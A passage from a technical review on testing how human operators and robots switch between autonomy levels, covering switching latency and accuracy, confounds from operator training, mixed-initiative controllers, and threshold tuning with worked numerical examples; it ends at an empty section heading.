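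Without an alarm, people took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot in waypoint travel than in teleoperation, because more autonomy had let them become absorbed in the arithmetic. The difference disappeared when the interface sounded an alarm and flashed an icon. In a switching trial, an operator might therefore be slower to leave autonomous search than joystick control, so testers should report latency separately for each direction of switching.

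*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) measured how long operators took to change the level themselves. Sixteen people used a ground robot to search a simulated disaster site for victims, and the analysis included 14 of these operators. They could drive the robot or let it follow a planned route by itself. In one of two five-minute runs, the screen also showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and laser noise, and a sound warned the operator when a score rose.

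Operators changed level significantly faster with these indicators (*p* = 0.040). The number of switches, the share of time spent driving and the number of victims found did not change significantly. Workload ratings fell (*p* = 0.007), and operators trusted their understanding of the situation more.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a display can shorten switching latency, but it isn't strong. The researchers made 12 comparisons and didn't correct for multiple comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. A standard correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.004, and none of the results meets that threshold. The two conditions again used different layouts, and more people found the layout without indicators harder than found the other layout harder. Some operators also waited for the three-second warning to finish before switching, so part of the latency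 came from a habit that a shorter sound might have removed.

Ruan and colleagues advised participants to switch to driving when the situation changed, for example when personal belongings appeared. This gave a clear moment from which to time each response, but the response time then measured how quickly people followed advice. No earlier trial had shown that driving was the better level at those moments. The researchers also excluded a woman who never used autonomy because she had "zero trust in any robot system". Her data would have been hard to analyse, but a refusal to use one of the levels is an important result in a test of whether people choose the right one.

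### Choosing behaviours for a team

In the third experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 11 people chose behaviours for three simulated robots, which had to tag three wandering opponents. To tag an opponent, two robots had to be close to it at the same time. At random intervals, a game of Tetris interrupted the operators, and they could not see or control the robots during the interruption.

In the simplest version, operators could only teleoperate. In the second version, they could also tell each robot to wander or to follow an opponent. They tended to set every robot wandering, then switch one to following when it came near an opponent. The robots spent more of the time in contact with opponents in this version than under teleoperation alone. They spent even more time in contact in two of the three versions in which robots could also change behaviour by themselves.

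The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from choosing between behaviours or from the behaviours themselves, because no version kept the robots in one autonomous behaviour throughout. Goodrich and colleagues reported contact time, the length of the game and the strategies they observed, but didn't score each choice against the best behaviour.

The fourth version added a command that moved the whole team to a chosen point, where the robots stopped. Very few people used it. Avoiding it may have been the right choice, because those who did use it got poor results while Tetris kept them away from the robots. Low use is therefore not clear evidence that operators misunderstood the command. When the researchers changed the robots so that they found something to do after the move, more people used it.

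The fourth experiment scored decisions directly, but these were decisions about plans, not levels. Thirty people chose paths and arrival times for three robots crossing risky terrain, and software calculated the cost of each plan. A map that let people alter individual paths led to more work and significantly costlier plans than the other displays, which showed arrival times, costs or both. The robots and the planning problem were the same for every display, so the result supports the lesson of the health bar. It does so with more people and an outcome that didn't depend on the display's instructions.

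### Comparing interventions with a known failure

Of these experiments, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* comes closest to comparing an operator's choice with an independent standard. Its 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot's actions were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a waypoint, which ended the run.

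The researchers had built a failure into each tunnel and set the baseline for intervening at ten seconds after the robot got stuck there. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover. The researchers then continued each simulation from the operator's waypoint and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored on its own.

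Overall, intermediate and experienced users improved on the robot's own performance, but novices did not improve on it significantly. In the third tunnel, the robot explored more when nobody intervened. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it chose a tunnel it had already visited, and only a few people noticed and corrected this.

The differences between groups may be less certain than they appear, because only five people were experienced users and the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that the researchers treated each person's four runs as independent. People's confidence did not reliably indicate their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediate users 4.2 and experienced users 6.8.

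The baseline represents the designers' view of when a person should step in. It also falls short of a reference level, because nobody tested whether intervening earlier or later would have been better. Adding the same waypoint at different times in the simulator could have tested that. Because an operator could give only one waypoint, the study can't show when people would have returned control to the robot or whether they would have chosen a different level.

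### Other recent trials

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared letting the operator switch autonomy levels with letting the robot switch them in a simulated office. Operators had a better grasp of the situation when they made the changes themselves, but their workload was higher and the team was less efficient. The performance measures were completion time, collisions, time spent in teleoperation and results on a secondary task. These allow the two arrangements to be compared, but they don't show how much of the inefficiency came from choosing the wrong level.

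The way a system returns to autonomy can make a count of switches hard to interpret. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two ways of controlling a simulated telepresence robot and found similar outcomes. One blended human and robot control. In the other, the robot drove itself until the user took over, and resumed driving whenever the user's input stopped. With the second method, the log records a change of level each time users let go of the controls, whether they trust the robot to continue or just want to rest their hand.

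*MOSAIC* (2026), a design for teams of ground robots, lets the operator drive a robot, give it a single task or leave it to carry out the mission. For some measurements, a robot suspends its mission and waits for the operator to choose the measurement location. That waiting time shouldn't count as evidence that the operator prefers less autonomy.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a live trial in which five experts overrode a real autonomous vessel. Each played a captain responsible for ten ferries from a control centre on shore, who had to watch a vessel with a problem and take over if necessary. The researchers used interviews to study situation awareness, workload and trust. The interviews can help designers improve a handover, but they don't show whether the experts took over at the right time.

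Operators of unmanned boats describe their everyday choices in *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025). One team uses planned routes in open water and a remote controller for docking, because its boats can't control every direction of movement independently. Others prefer manual control when the boat is in sight and exact coordinates don't matter. These habits suggest sensible ways to divide a mission and levels to try in each part. Two operators said their decision often depends on how much they trust the camera picture, which is delayed and has a narrow view. A better video link could therefore change their choices even if the boat's autonomy stayed the same.

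Drone operators may have less opportunity to choose the level. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, argues that existing spatial interfaces mostly keep the operator at one level. Some offer manual control of a single vehicle, while others let the operator plan for a whole fleet but require them to leave the mission view to control one drone. With the second kind, switching latency would include the time needed to change views and work out what the drone was doing, even if the operator had recognised the right level immediately.

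## Separating the operator's performance from the vehicle's

An overall accuracy of 75% can come from a weak vehicle with a strong operator, or the other way round. Suppose the search robot signals 77% of required switches, and its operator acts correctly on 98% of those signals but never switches without one. The team makes about 75% of the required switches:

0.77 × 0.98 ≈ 0.75

A team in which the robot signals 98% of cases and the operator acts correctly on 77% of those gets the same score as a team in which both figures are about 87%. From the score alone, a tester can't tell whether to improve the robot's sensors or the operator's training.

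Operators can also hide a vehicle's weakness. Suppose the operator of the robot that signals 77% of events also spots half of the unsignalled ones in the camera picture, and acts correctly on 98% of all the events signalled or spotted. The score rises to about 87%, although the robot has not changed.

### How operators change the score

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviews experiments on people who supervise vehicles and other automation. Many of these experiments involved aircraft, missiles or target detection rather than a choice of autonomy level, so they are better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it would be in a trial of switching between autonomy levels.

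A busy operator notices warnings later or misses them, so workload mainly affects latency and detection. Squire and colleagues (2006) found that people playing a simulated robot game took several seconds longer to respond after switching tasks, especially when automation was involved. The vehicle can also create the workload. When Ruff and colleagues (2002) had people supervise simulated drones that were 95% reliable and asked for consent before acting, participants worked harder because they double-checked the automation.

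Poor situation awareness mainly reduces detection, because an operator who has lost track of the robot may not realise that the best level of autonomy has changed. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) had people watch video from a drone and a ground robot, and report whenever the icon of a known target moved on the map. Accuracy was very low, especially when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. An indicator that draws attention to one event may therefore make an operator miss another.

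Fatigue probably affects detection and latency too, though the evidence is less direct. Chen and colleagues list fatigue as a source of stress, and warn that supervising a fully autonomous system becomes a vigilance task, which can make operators complacent. Fatigue also builds up as operators gain practice, so the two effects could offset each other and leave the score steady over a long session.

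Too much trust leads operators to leave a robot in autonomous search after it can no longer search effectively, which lowers detection. Manzey and colleagues (2008) gave people an automated aid that occasionally misdiagnosed faults, and about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Too little trust leads operators to switch to manual control unnecessarily and to respond more slowly while they check whether a warning is real.

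The vehicle's warnings affect how much operators trust it. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that false alarms made people less willing to act on an alert, while missed alarms made them less willing to assume that all was well when the system was silent. Operators' confidence in themselves also affects which level of autonomy they choose. According to Chen and colleagues, Lee and Moray found that people tended to use manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. Two people who trust a robot equally may therefore choose different levels.

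Lack of skill can affect all three scores. A novice may not recognise trouble, may not know which level can deal with it, or may take a long time to find the right menu. In *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues had 13 soldiers control an unmanned vehicle on a desert course at Fort Bliss, Texas, from inside another moving vehicle. Each soldier completed two missions in each of three modes. In one, they used the joystick throughout. In another, the vehicle drove itself and they took over by joystick at obstacles. In the third, they intervened with a "steerable waypoint", a target 20 to 60 metres ahead that they could move while the software chose the path.

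The soldiers had half a day's training, whereas Alban and colleagues would expect several weeks for a new military system. The soldiers understood so little about when to use each mode that the experimenters prompted them during the missions. A switching score from such a trial would therefore partly measure the experimenters' judgement.

Alban and colleagues thought lack of training was a major reason for the soldiers' poor performance with the new technology, but the soldiers complained of a "lack of vehicle response" from the steerable waypoint. Since nobody received longer training, we can't tell from the experiment whether more training would have helped or whether the design was at fault.

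Preference for manual control mainly affects which level operators select and how often they switch unnecessarily. It differs from low trust because an operator may believe that the autonomy would do better and still want to steer. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2007), participants knew that an automated target detector was better than they were, but 84% tended not to use it. All the soldiers at Fort Bliss were tank drivers, trained to control their vehicle directly at all times, and they rated teleoperation 9 out of 10, autonomy 7 and the steerable waypoint 4. Joystick missions were also about seven minutes faster than the others, so these ratings may not reflect bias.

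Confusion about the current mode mainly reduces detection. An operator who thinks the robot is searching autonomously, when it has stopped at its last waypoint, sees no reason to switch. Mumaw and colleagues (2001) found that pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid. Operators who make every change themselves should do better, but they can still forget which level they chose or fail to notice that a command didn't take effect.

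Operators who trade accuracy for speed have shorter latency but select less well. Mosier and colleagues (2007) found that pilots under time pressure made quicker, less accurate decisions because they didn't use all the available information. In a study by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), people with limited time to redirect a missile often picked an adequate missile rather than the best one. The search robot's operator might similarly settle for waypoint travel in the rubble.

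### Comparing vehicles with different operators

These effects can reverse a comparison between two vehicles. Suppose their true accuracies are as follows:

| | Trained operators | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 90% | 70% |
| Vehicle B | 80% | 60% |

Vehicle A scores 10 percentage points higher than vehicle B, whether the operators are novices or trained. But if the tester uses novices for A and trained operators for B, A scores 70% and B scores 80%. The worse vehicle looks 10 points better because the 20-point effect of training outweighs the 10-point difference between the vehicles.

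A less extreme imbalance can also mislead. In this example, with shares written as decimals, the apparent lead of A in percentage points is:

10 + 20 × (share of A's operators who are trained − share of B's operators who are trained)

If 30% of vehicle A's operators and 80% of vehicle B's are trained, the vehicles appear equally good. A larger trial with the same imbalance would only make the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion.

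Matching the groups by training would help but might leave other differences. Chiou and colleagues found that personality, experience with robots or video games, and ways of exploring a map can cause large variations in results. *Towards the principled study of variable autonomy in mobile robot*, a pilot study of a robot at several autonomy levels, also describes how difficult it is to design tasks and conditions that eliminate confounds. Randomly assigning people to vehicles prevents systematic differences, but with only ten people per vehicle, the groups could easily differ by chance.

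### Testing the same people on every vehicle

The tester can avoid differences between groups by having everyone operate both vehicles, half starting with A and half with B. In the Birmingham maze experiment, Chiou and colleagues used all six possible orders of the three kinds of control. They also showed different but equally difficult pictures of objects each time, so that nobody could answer from memory. Balancing the orders exactly required a multiple of six people, so losing the data from one of the 24 participants left them slightly uneven.

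Balancing the order of two conditions only works if practice in each helps performance in the other by the same amount. In an experiment on shared control of a robot, Poncela and colleagues found that people who did complex tasks first showed no further learning on simpler ones, while people who started with simple tasks were still learning when they reached the harder ones.

Suppose practice on A raises an operator's later score on B by 10 points, but practice on B raises their later score on A by only 2. Half the operators get each benefit, so the average score rises by 5 points for B and 1 point for A. The balanced trial therefore favours B by 4 points. The tester can check for this by comparing only the scores from each operator's first vehicle, although this discards half the data and brings back any differences between the groups.

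Training everyone to a criterion reduces learning during the trial but may not stop it. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023), 20 people each drove a simulated search mission five times, half of them with operator-initiated switching and half with mixed-initiative switching. Everyone first trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit without a collision. Sensor noise and a picture task came at random moments in each mission, so that participants could learn the skills but not when to expect these difficulties.

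Participants seemed to improve at both the driving and the picture task, and they had not reached a plateau after five missions and about 75 minutes. Training had brought them to a minimum standard, based on pilot tests and earlier work, but not to their best. Chiou and colleagues thought learning might have partly confounded one of their own earlier comparisons of the two kinds of switching. A tester could check for this by having operators return to their first vehicle at the end. If they score much better than before, they were still learning during the comparison.

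### Measuring the operator's state

Testers can also measure factors such as the operator's workload and trust, then use them as covariates, variables that a statistical analysis accounts for when comparing the vehicles. In *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, Donmez, Pina and Cummings recommend recording the operator's state and the surrounding conditions when an event occurs, because these can explain some of the variation in how people respond.

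Testers can more safely adjust scores for operator characteristics measured before anyone uses either vehicle, such as gaming experience or general trust in automation, than for workload during the trial. Suppose vehicle A has a confusing display, which raises workload and so lowers accuracy by 8 points. Adjusting both vehicles' scores to the same workload would remove that 8-point loss and hide a fault in A. Workload is still useful for explaining why a vehicle scored badly.

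People also interpret rating scales differently. Some report their peak workload, while others report the average. Donmez and colleagues describe a study in which about half the participants rated their situation awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the rest by how much they thought they had overlooked. Such ratings can't account for anything that operators don't know they overlooked.

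Asking operators direct questions can reveal differences that their ratings don't. At Fort Bliss, soldiers' ratings of their situation awareness did not differ significantly among the three modes, perhaps because the soldiers didn't understand the scale. But when experimenters asked them to predict something, such as how long the vehicle would take to reach a point, they answered significantly more slowly with the steerable waypoint than with either of the other modes.

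Soldiers answered the awareness questions in 8.8 seconds on average when they combined autonomy with joystick takeovers, compared with 11.3 seconds with the joystick alone and 12.8 with the steerable waypoint. Alban and colleagues concluded that autonomy reduces awareness because the operator isn't continuously engaged with the vehicle, but this seems too broad given these times.

Measuring the operator's state can also change the result. Donmez and Cummings warn in *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* that pausing a task and blanking the screen to ask questions may affect performance, workload and timing. In a switching trial, operators could also take the pause as a sign that something important had just happened. The tester could ask these questions in separate legs and leave those legs out of the latency score.

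### Estimating separate effects

If each person uses several vehicles, a statistical model can estimate how much of the score comes from the vehicle and how much from the operator:

score = overall average + vehicle effect + operator effect + interaction + chance

The operator effect is how much better or worse a person does than average across all the vehicles. The interaction is how much better or worse that person does with a particular vehicle than the operator and vehicle effects together predict. A mixed model treats the operators as a sample from a larger population, which suits a trial meant to predict how other people will perform. Alban and colleagues used such a model, with two missions per soldier in each mode. The repetition is needed to tell whether a soldier did unusually well in a mode because it suited them or because they were lucky.

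If only novices used vehicle A and only trained operators used vehicle B, no model can separate the differences between the vehicles from the differences between the groups. A model also can't remove the effect of something all the operators share. The 13 soldiers were all male tank drivers with half a day's training, so their results can't show how much their background affected their use of autonomy.

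The choice of scale also affects whether A's advantage appears to depend on training. Many models of right and wrong choices use odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With trained operators, the odds are 9 for A and 4 for B, a ratio of 2.25. With novices, they are about 2.3 and 1.5, a ratio of about 1.56. A model based on odds would therefore show that A's advantage depends on training, even though the gap is 10 percentage points in both groups. Reporting the original percentages as well shows where this interaction comes from.

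### Logs, benchmarks and replays

A log of the warnings can resolve the ambiguity in the 75% score. With 100 required switches, there would be about 75 correct responses in either case, but the log would show 77 warnings if the robot was the weaker part and 98 if the operator was. Similarly, logging the time of each step from the event to the engagement of the new level shows where most of the latency occurred.

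But a weakness at the operator's step may still be the vehicle's fault, for example if its warnings are too faint. Pina and colleagues note that when an operator has several robots, it is also difficult to tell whether a robot is waiting because the operator has lost awareness of it or because the operator is busy elsewhere. Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the warning, though people don't always think about what they are looking at.

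A scripted operator is a program that follows a fixed rule, such as engaging joystick control two seconds after any warning about stairs, so it removes human variation completely. If the robot signals 77% of required switches, the scripted operator would make 77% of them every time, apart from any failure to engage the new level. This tests the robot's sensing and engagement well, but it can't show whether people would notice or understand the warning.

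A human expert is more realistic. In the 2023 learning experiment, an experimenter with substantial experience of the robot completed one mission with each kind of switching, to compare with the participants. If an expert does badly, more training for the others is unlikely to solve the problem. If the expert does well, the vehicle is at least usable by someone who knows it, but the expert may be relying on knowledge that the display doesn't provide. A single mission with each kind of switching also can't show how much the expert's performance varies.

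A benchmark set by an expert can favour the kind of control the expert used. At Fort Bliss, researchers treated the path an expert drove by joystick as the ideal route and measured how far other runs deviated from it. An autonomous vehicle that took a different but equally safe path around an obstacle would therefore have scored worse. Average deviation at the obstacles was 1.21 metres both with the joystick alone and with autonomy plus joystick takeovers. The averages may match because soldiers were expected to steer around the obstacles by joystick in both modes.

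Replaying recorded vehicle data to many operators shows how much people differ when the vehicle's behaviour is identical, as in the earlier study of operator expertise in tunnels. To compare two vehicles, a tester could record both at the same stairwell and ask the same operators to choose a level for each. Replaying the recordings also avoids variation between runs. When Chiou and colleagues worked with a real robot, its top speed varied slightly with battery charge, and daylight changed the camera picture.

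A recording can only test the operator's choice up to the first switch, because it can't show how the vehicle would have behaved afterward. It also doesn't test whether the vehicle engages the chosen level. People who know that nothing can break may be more willing to leave a vehicle alone, so the tester should repeat some of the events with a live vehicle.

### When the better vehicle depends on the operator

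Even if all these remedies work well, they may not produce a single score for the vehicle, because the same alerts can affect operators differently. Chen and Terrence (2009) compared alerts that often gave false alarms with alerts that often missed problems. People who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention generally did worse with false alarms because they stopped using the automation, while those who rated themselves as poor at it did worse with missed problems because they relied on the automation too much.

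Two vehicles with these different faults might produce the following illustrative scores:

| | Vehicle with many false alarms | Vehicle with many missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operators with high attentional control | 70% | 85% |
| Operators with low attentional control | 80% | 65% |

If the two groups are the same size, both vehicles average 75%, although their averages differ within each group. If three-quarters of the operators have high attentional control, the vehicle with false alarms averages 72.5% and the one with missed alarms 80%. If only a quarter do, the averages are 77.5% and 70%, and the vehicle with false alarms looks better. A single average therefore depends on the mix of operators as well as the vehicle.

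In the RoboLeader experiment, the best level of autonomy seemed to depend on the operator's spatial ability, which may be another interaction. Small trials can easily miss interactions, because detecting a difference in one vehicle's advantage between two groups takes about four times as many operators as detecting an average advantage of the same size. When there is evidence of an interaction, the tester should report each group's score separately so that buyers can work out the average for their own staff.

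Vehicles A and B are a simpler case. Each vehicle's score depends on training, but A leads by 10 points in both groups, so a tester can summarise the comparison in one number.

### Does the score measure the vehicle?

Donmez and colleagues propose five criteria for choosing a metric: experimental constraints, such as time and cost; how much the metric adds to understanding; construct validity; statistical efficiency; and the efficiency of the measuring technique, including whether it disturbs the participants. Construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to represent, matters most here. They divide it into sensitivity (the ability to distinguish similar things) and reliability.

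To check sensitivity, a tester could deliberately make the search robot worse, for example by delaying every warning by five seconds. A good measure of the vehicle should get worse too, but skilled operators might compensate by watching the camera more closely. Donmez and colleagues describe a similar problem with using task performance to measure workload. People with spare capacity work harder, so their performance starts to fall only when the workload is already high.

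The score should also separate the vehicle's effect from other causes. Donmez and colleagues give the example of sweating, which researchers have used to measure workload but which also increases with stress. To check this, the tester could leave the robot unchanged and ask operators to do arithmetic while they supervise it. If accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, the score depends on something besides the vehicle.

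A score is reliable only if it measures the same thing for every operator on every occasion. Accuracy may mostly reflect the quality of the warnings if the operator relies on the display, but it may reflect memory if the operator remembers the building. The same person may rely on the display in the first run and on memory by the fifth, so what the score measures can change even when the score stays the same.

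Switching accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a team reaches the right level, but it can measure the vehicle's performance only with the controls described above. Those controls also raise the risk of false positives. For example, testing ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level gives a 40% chance of at least one.

Researchers have no agreed way to weigh these advantages and drawbacks. Donmez and Cummings asked 31 human factors practitioners to choose workload measures for a hypothetical experiment, then gave them two methods for weighting the criteria. Most found the criteria very useful, but most had already chosen the measures that the methods recommended. The criteria may therefore be more useful as a checklist than as weighted inputs to a formula.

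### When to leave the operator in the score

Separating the operator's performance from the vehicle's can be the wrong goal, because nobody will use the vehicle without an operator. Steinfeld and colleagues define system performance as how well people and robots perform as a team. A robot that detects every hazard but overwhelms its operator with warnings is a poor system, yet it would look good on a score that removed the effect of workload. They also advise recruiting participants with a broad range of experience as robots reach users who aren't experts.

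The same argument applies to training. In a search-and-rescue study, Marble and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to get familiar with a robot that had several levels of autonomy. They thought this was too short but realistic, because an operator might train once and then rarely use the robot. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, operators with minimal training had to learn on the job how to steer robots over rubble and stairs. Results from experts wouldn't have shown how well such teams would perform.

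For a decision about buying or deploying a vehicle, the combined score is therefore the right one, provided that the operators have the skills, training and workload that the real ones will have. Suppose only 30% of a fire service's operators are trained. Vehicle A would average 76% with them:

0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 70% = 76%

A third vehicle that scored 78% with every operator would be the better purchase, even though A scores higher with trained operators. If the service could train half its staff, A's average would rise to 80% and A would be the better choice, before counting the cost of training.

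An engineer improving vehicle A needs the separate scores, because the 76% doesn't show whether to change the sensors, the display or the training course. A buyer who wants to hold the manufacturer to a contract also needs them, because the manufacturer doesn't control who operates the vehicle or how tired they are. The contract could require the vehicle to signal at least 95% of required switches within three seconds, and set a separate target for how many of those signals a specified group of operators notices and understands.

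## Judging a vehicle that changes its own level

When a vehicle changes its own level, its log shows when the software commanded each change and which level it selected. A tester can compare these commands with the reference levels, using the same scores as for an operator, without having to infer the software's performance from an operator's choices. If the search robot enters 40 patches of rubble in autonomous search and commands joystick control in time at 34 of them, it has detected 85% of the required switches, regardless of how distracted its operator was.

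The operator still affects what happens after a vehicle changes its own level. If a robot switches to joystick control while its operator is reading a report, nobody is steering it. The tester should log both when the robot commands the switch and when the operator first moves the stick. The vehicle alone causes any delay before the command, but the alert and the operator also contribute to any delay after it. A robot can switch to autonomous search without the operator's help, but the operator can cancel the switch a second later.

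It helps to test the same software with the operator, the software, or both able to change the autonomy level. When only the operator can switch, the software can record the switches it would have made, and the tester can score them without anyone having reacted to them. When only the software can switch, the trial shows the effects of its decisions. When both can switch, the trial shows the results that users of a mixed-initiative vehicle would get and whether the operator's interventions help.

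### Monitoring progress towards the goal

Chiou and colleagues built a mixed-initiative controller for a robot with two levels, joystick control and autonomous navigation. It compares the robot's speed with the speed recommended by a route planner. The planner's map leaves out unexpected obstacles and sensor noise, so the recommendation is roughly what the robot could manage if nothing went wrong:

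error = planner's speed − robot's speed towards the goal

A robot may slow down briefly for many reasons, so the controller uses a running average instead of a single reading to decide when to switch. The newest reading counts for 6% of the average and the previous average for 94%. In the first version, the controller changed the level whenever this average passed 0.07 metres per second, whoever was driving.

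The largest error the controller can register is 0.1 metres per second. If the average starts at zero and the robot stops completely, the average would pass the threshold after 20 readings. A stall of ten readings would raise it only to about 0.046, which is too low to cause a switch.

To choose these numbers, Chiou and colleagues replayed recordings from the 2016 Birmingham experiment through the controller. They tried many combinations and kept the one that best matched the timing of the operators' switches, with a penalty for each switch that no operator had made. The threshold therefore represents the loss of progress at which people tended to switch, which may not be the point at which switching helps. Some of those people probably switched more often than they needed to, and the controller could end up doing the same. If the researchers had had reference levels for the maze, they could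 have tuned the controller to the required switches instead.

In a pilot test, the first version switched far too often. The second version used fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp threshold with overlapping categories, here small, medium and large errors. It switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably backing out of trouble. After each switch, it restarted the average and waited at least a couple of seconds before switching again.

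The controller measures whether the current driver is doing badly, but not whether the other driver would do better. Chiou and colleagues assume that whoever receives control can fix the problem. This would be false if, for example, sensor noise stopped the robot while its operator was busy with something else. On the search robot, the controller would also need a way to choose between two alternative levels.

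Sixteen people from the 2016 experiment came back about seven months later and drove through the same simulated maze twice more. Both they and the controller could switch the level of autonomy on one trip, but only the controller could on the other. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen announced each switch the controller made.

| Average result | Only operator switches | Either switches | Only controller switches |
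|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 424.8 s | 378.0 s | 400.4 s |
| Workload rating | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Number of switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Both new arrangements were significantly faster than operator-initiated switching and led to lower workload ratings. But the results for operator-initiated switching came from the original experiment, so everyone had more practice by the time they used the controller. When both the operator and the controller could switch, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four people it made none. So few switches seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds, although having the controller as a backup may have let people concentrate on the picture task. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

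The trips on which only the controller could switch levels are better evidence of how well it chooses, because nobody could correct it. It switched about three times per trip, close to the four or fewer switches needed to use the joystick only in the noisy area. The similar number is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the controller chose well, because Chiou and colleagues did not score whether each switch came at the right place.

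### When the operator and the vehicle disagree

The controller did less well on a real robot. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier work, drove it around part of a university building. They had to stop in the middle of each of three search areas and identify a hazard sign and a toy animal representing a victim. A box missing from the map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with the laser.

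| Average result | Joystick only | Only operator switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload rating | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Number of switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operator-initiated switching was significantly faster than the joystick alone. Mixed-initiative switching did not differ significantly from either. Of its 15.1 switches, the controller made 3.4 and the operators made 11.7, more than they made when only they could switch.

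Chiou and colleagues attribute the extra switches to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The controller was still measuring progress towards the middle of the search area, so it treated the detour as poor driving and switched to autonomous navigation. The operators then switched back to joystick control. The controller's pause of a couple of seconds between switches did not prevent this, because looking at a sign could take longer.

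People took longer to finish when the controller switched more often (*r* = 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed them down, or the controller may have intervened more because they were already slow. Comparing each person's progress just before and after a switch would help tell these explanations apart.

An operator who overrides the vehicle to read a sign has a goal that the software doesn't know about, and is probably right. In other cases the operator may be wrong, so a tester has to compare both the vehicle's switch and the override with the reference level. Suppose a vehicle with two levels makes 40 switches:

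| Vehicle's switch | Operator kept it | Operator reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference level | 24 | 6 |
| Did not match the reference level | 4 | 6 |

Operators reversed 12 switches, but six of those switches had been correct. A tester who counted every override as a vehicle error would find 12 errors, close to the true total of ten, but would wrongly include the six correct switches and miss four real errors. The overrides also didn't improve accuracy, since the team ended up at the right level 30 times, the same number as the vehicle had chosen correctly.

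An operator may leave a wrong level change in place because they didn't notice it or because they trust the vehicle too much. Before scoring an override as a mistake, the tester should check that the operator was pursuing the goal for which the reference levels were set. The tester might be able to find this out by watching a recording of the run with the operator and asking about each override.

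Norton, Admoni and colleagues suggest in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* that, in safety-critical work, a higher share of switches started by people indicates poorer performance. This share can mislead, because a controller that interferes a lot can lower it just by switching more often. In Chiou and colleagues' results, operators started about 90% of the mixed-initiative switches in the simulator, where the controller seemed helpful, but only 77% on the real robot, where it got in the way.

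Taking the choice away from operators prevents these conflicts, but it can weaken their understanding of the situation, as in the 2025 simulated-office experiment. Chiou and colleagues instead propose controllers that predict where the operator wants to go, explain their switches or let the operator refuse a handover. A refusal leaves the level unchanged, so it should be logged as a separate event.

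### Setting the threshold

Like an operator, a vehicle with a lower threshold for switching levels misses fewer required switches but makes more unneeded ones. Unlike people, software can process the same recordings again at a different threshold, so a tester can measure this trade-off without a new trial for each setting.

The best setting depends on how serious each error is and how often the vehicle needs to switch. In the earlier example, staying in autonomous search throughout the rubble wastes 112 seconds. Suppose an unneeded handover wastes 16 seconds, because each switch takes 8 seconds and the operator immediately switches back. The illustrative losses below are for 100 legs.

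| Threshold | Required switches made | Unneeded switches | Loss if half the legs need a switch | Loss if one leg in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 40% | 600 s | 632 s |
| Middle | 85% | 20% | 1,000 s | 456 s |
| High | 60% | 5% | 2,280 s | 520 s |

The low threshold is best in a trial where half the legs need a switch, but the middle threshold is best when only one in ten does. A designer who tuned the robot on a trial where many legs need a switch would therefore make it switch too readily in ordinary use.

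Unneeded switches can also do harm beyond wasting time. Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, describes how designers make alarms for rare disasters, such as aircraft engine failure, very sensitive because a miss would be so serious. Repeated false alarms can then lead operators to ignore a real one. A robot that keeps handing over control without good reason could likewise lead its operator to ignore a necessary handover, and a short trial might not reveal this.

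Even a well-chosen threshold can cause rapid switching if conditions stay close to it. Suppose the search robot rates ground roughness from 0 to 1, and uses joystick control above 0.70 and autonomous search below it. If it starts in autonomous search and its next five readings are 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.66, it will change level four times.

Separate upward and downward thresholds prevent this. If the robot hands over above 0.70 but returns to autonomous search only below 0.50, the same readings cause one switch. But the gap also keeps the robot under joystick control on ground rated 0.60, even if autonomous search would be better there.

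Another remedy is for the robot to wait until the reading has stayed above the threshold for three seconds, but this would add three seconds to its switching latency at the stairwell. The delay could instead apply only when the robot returns to autonomy, which is usually less urgent. For example, the telepresence robot in *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) resumes driving when the user's input stops. Without a delay, a user who relaxed their grip for half a second would cause two switches.

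A test of either remedy should include some legs where conditions stay close to the threshold for a while, because a course with only smooth floors and deep rubble would never expose the problem. On those legs, the tester can count how often the vehicle reverses its own switch within, say, ten seconds.

### Monitoring the operator

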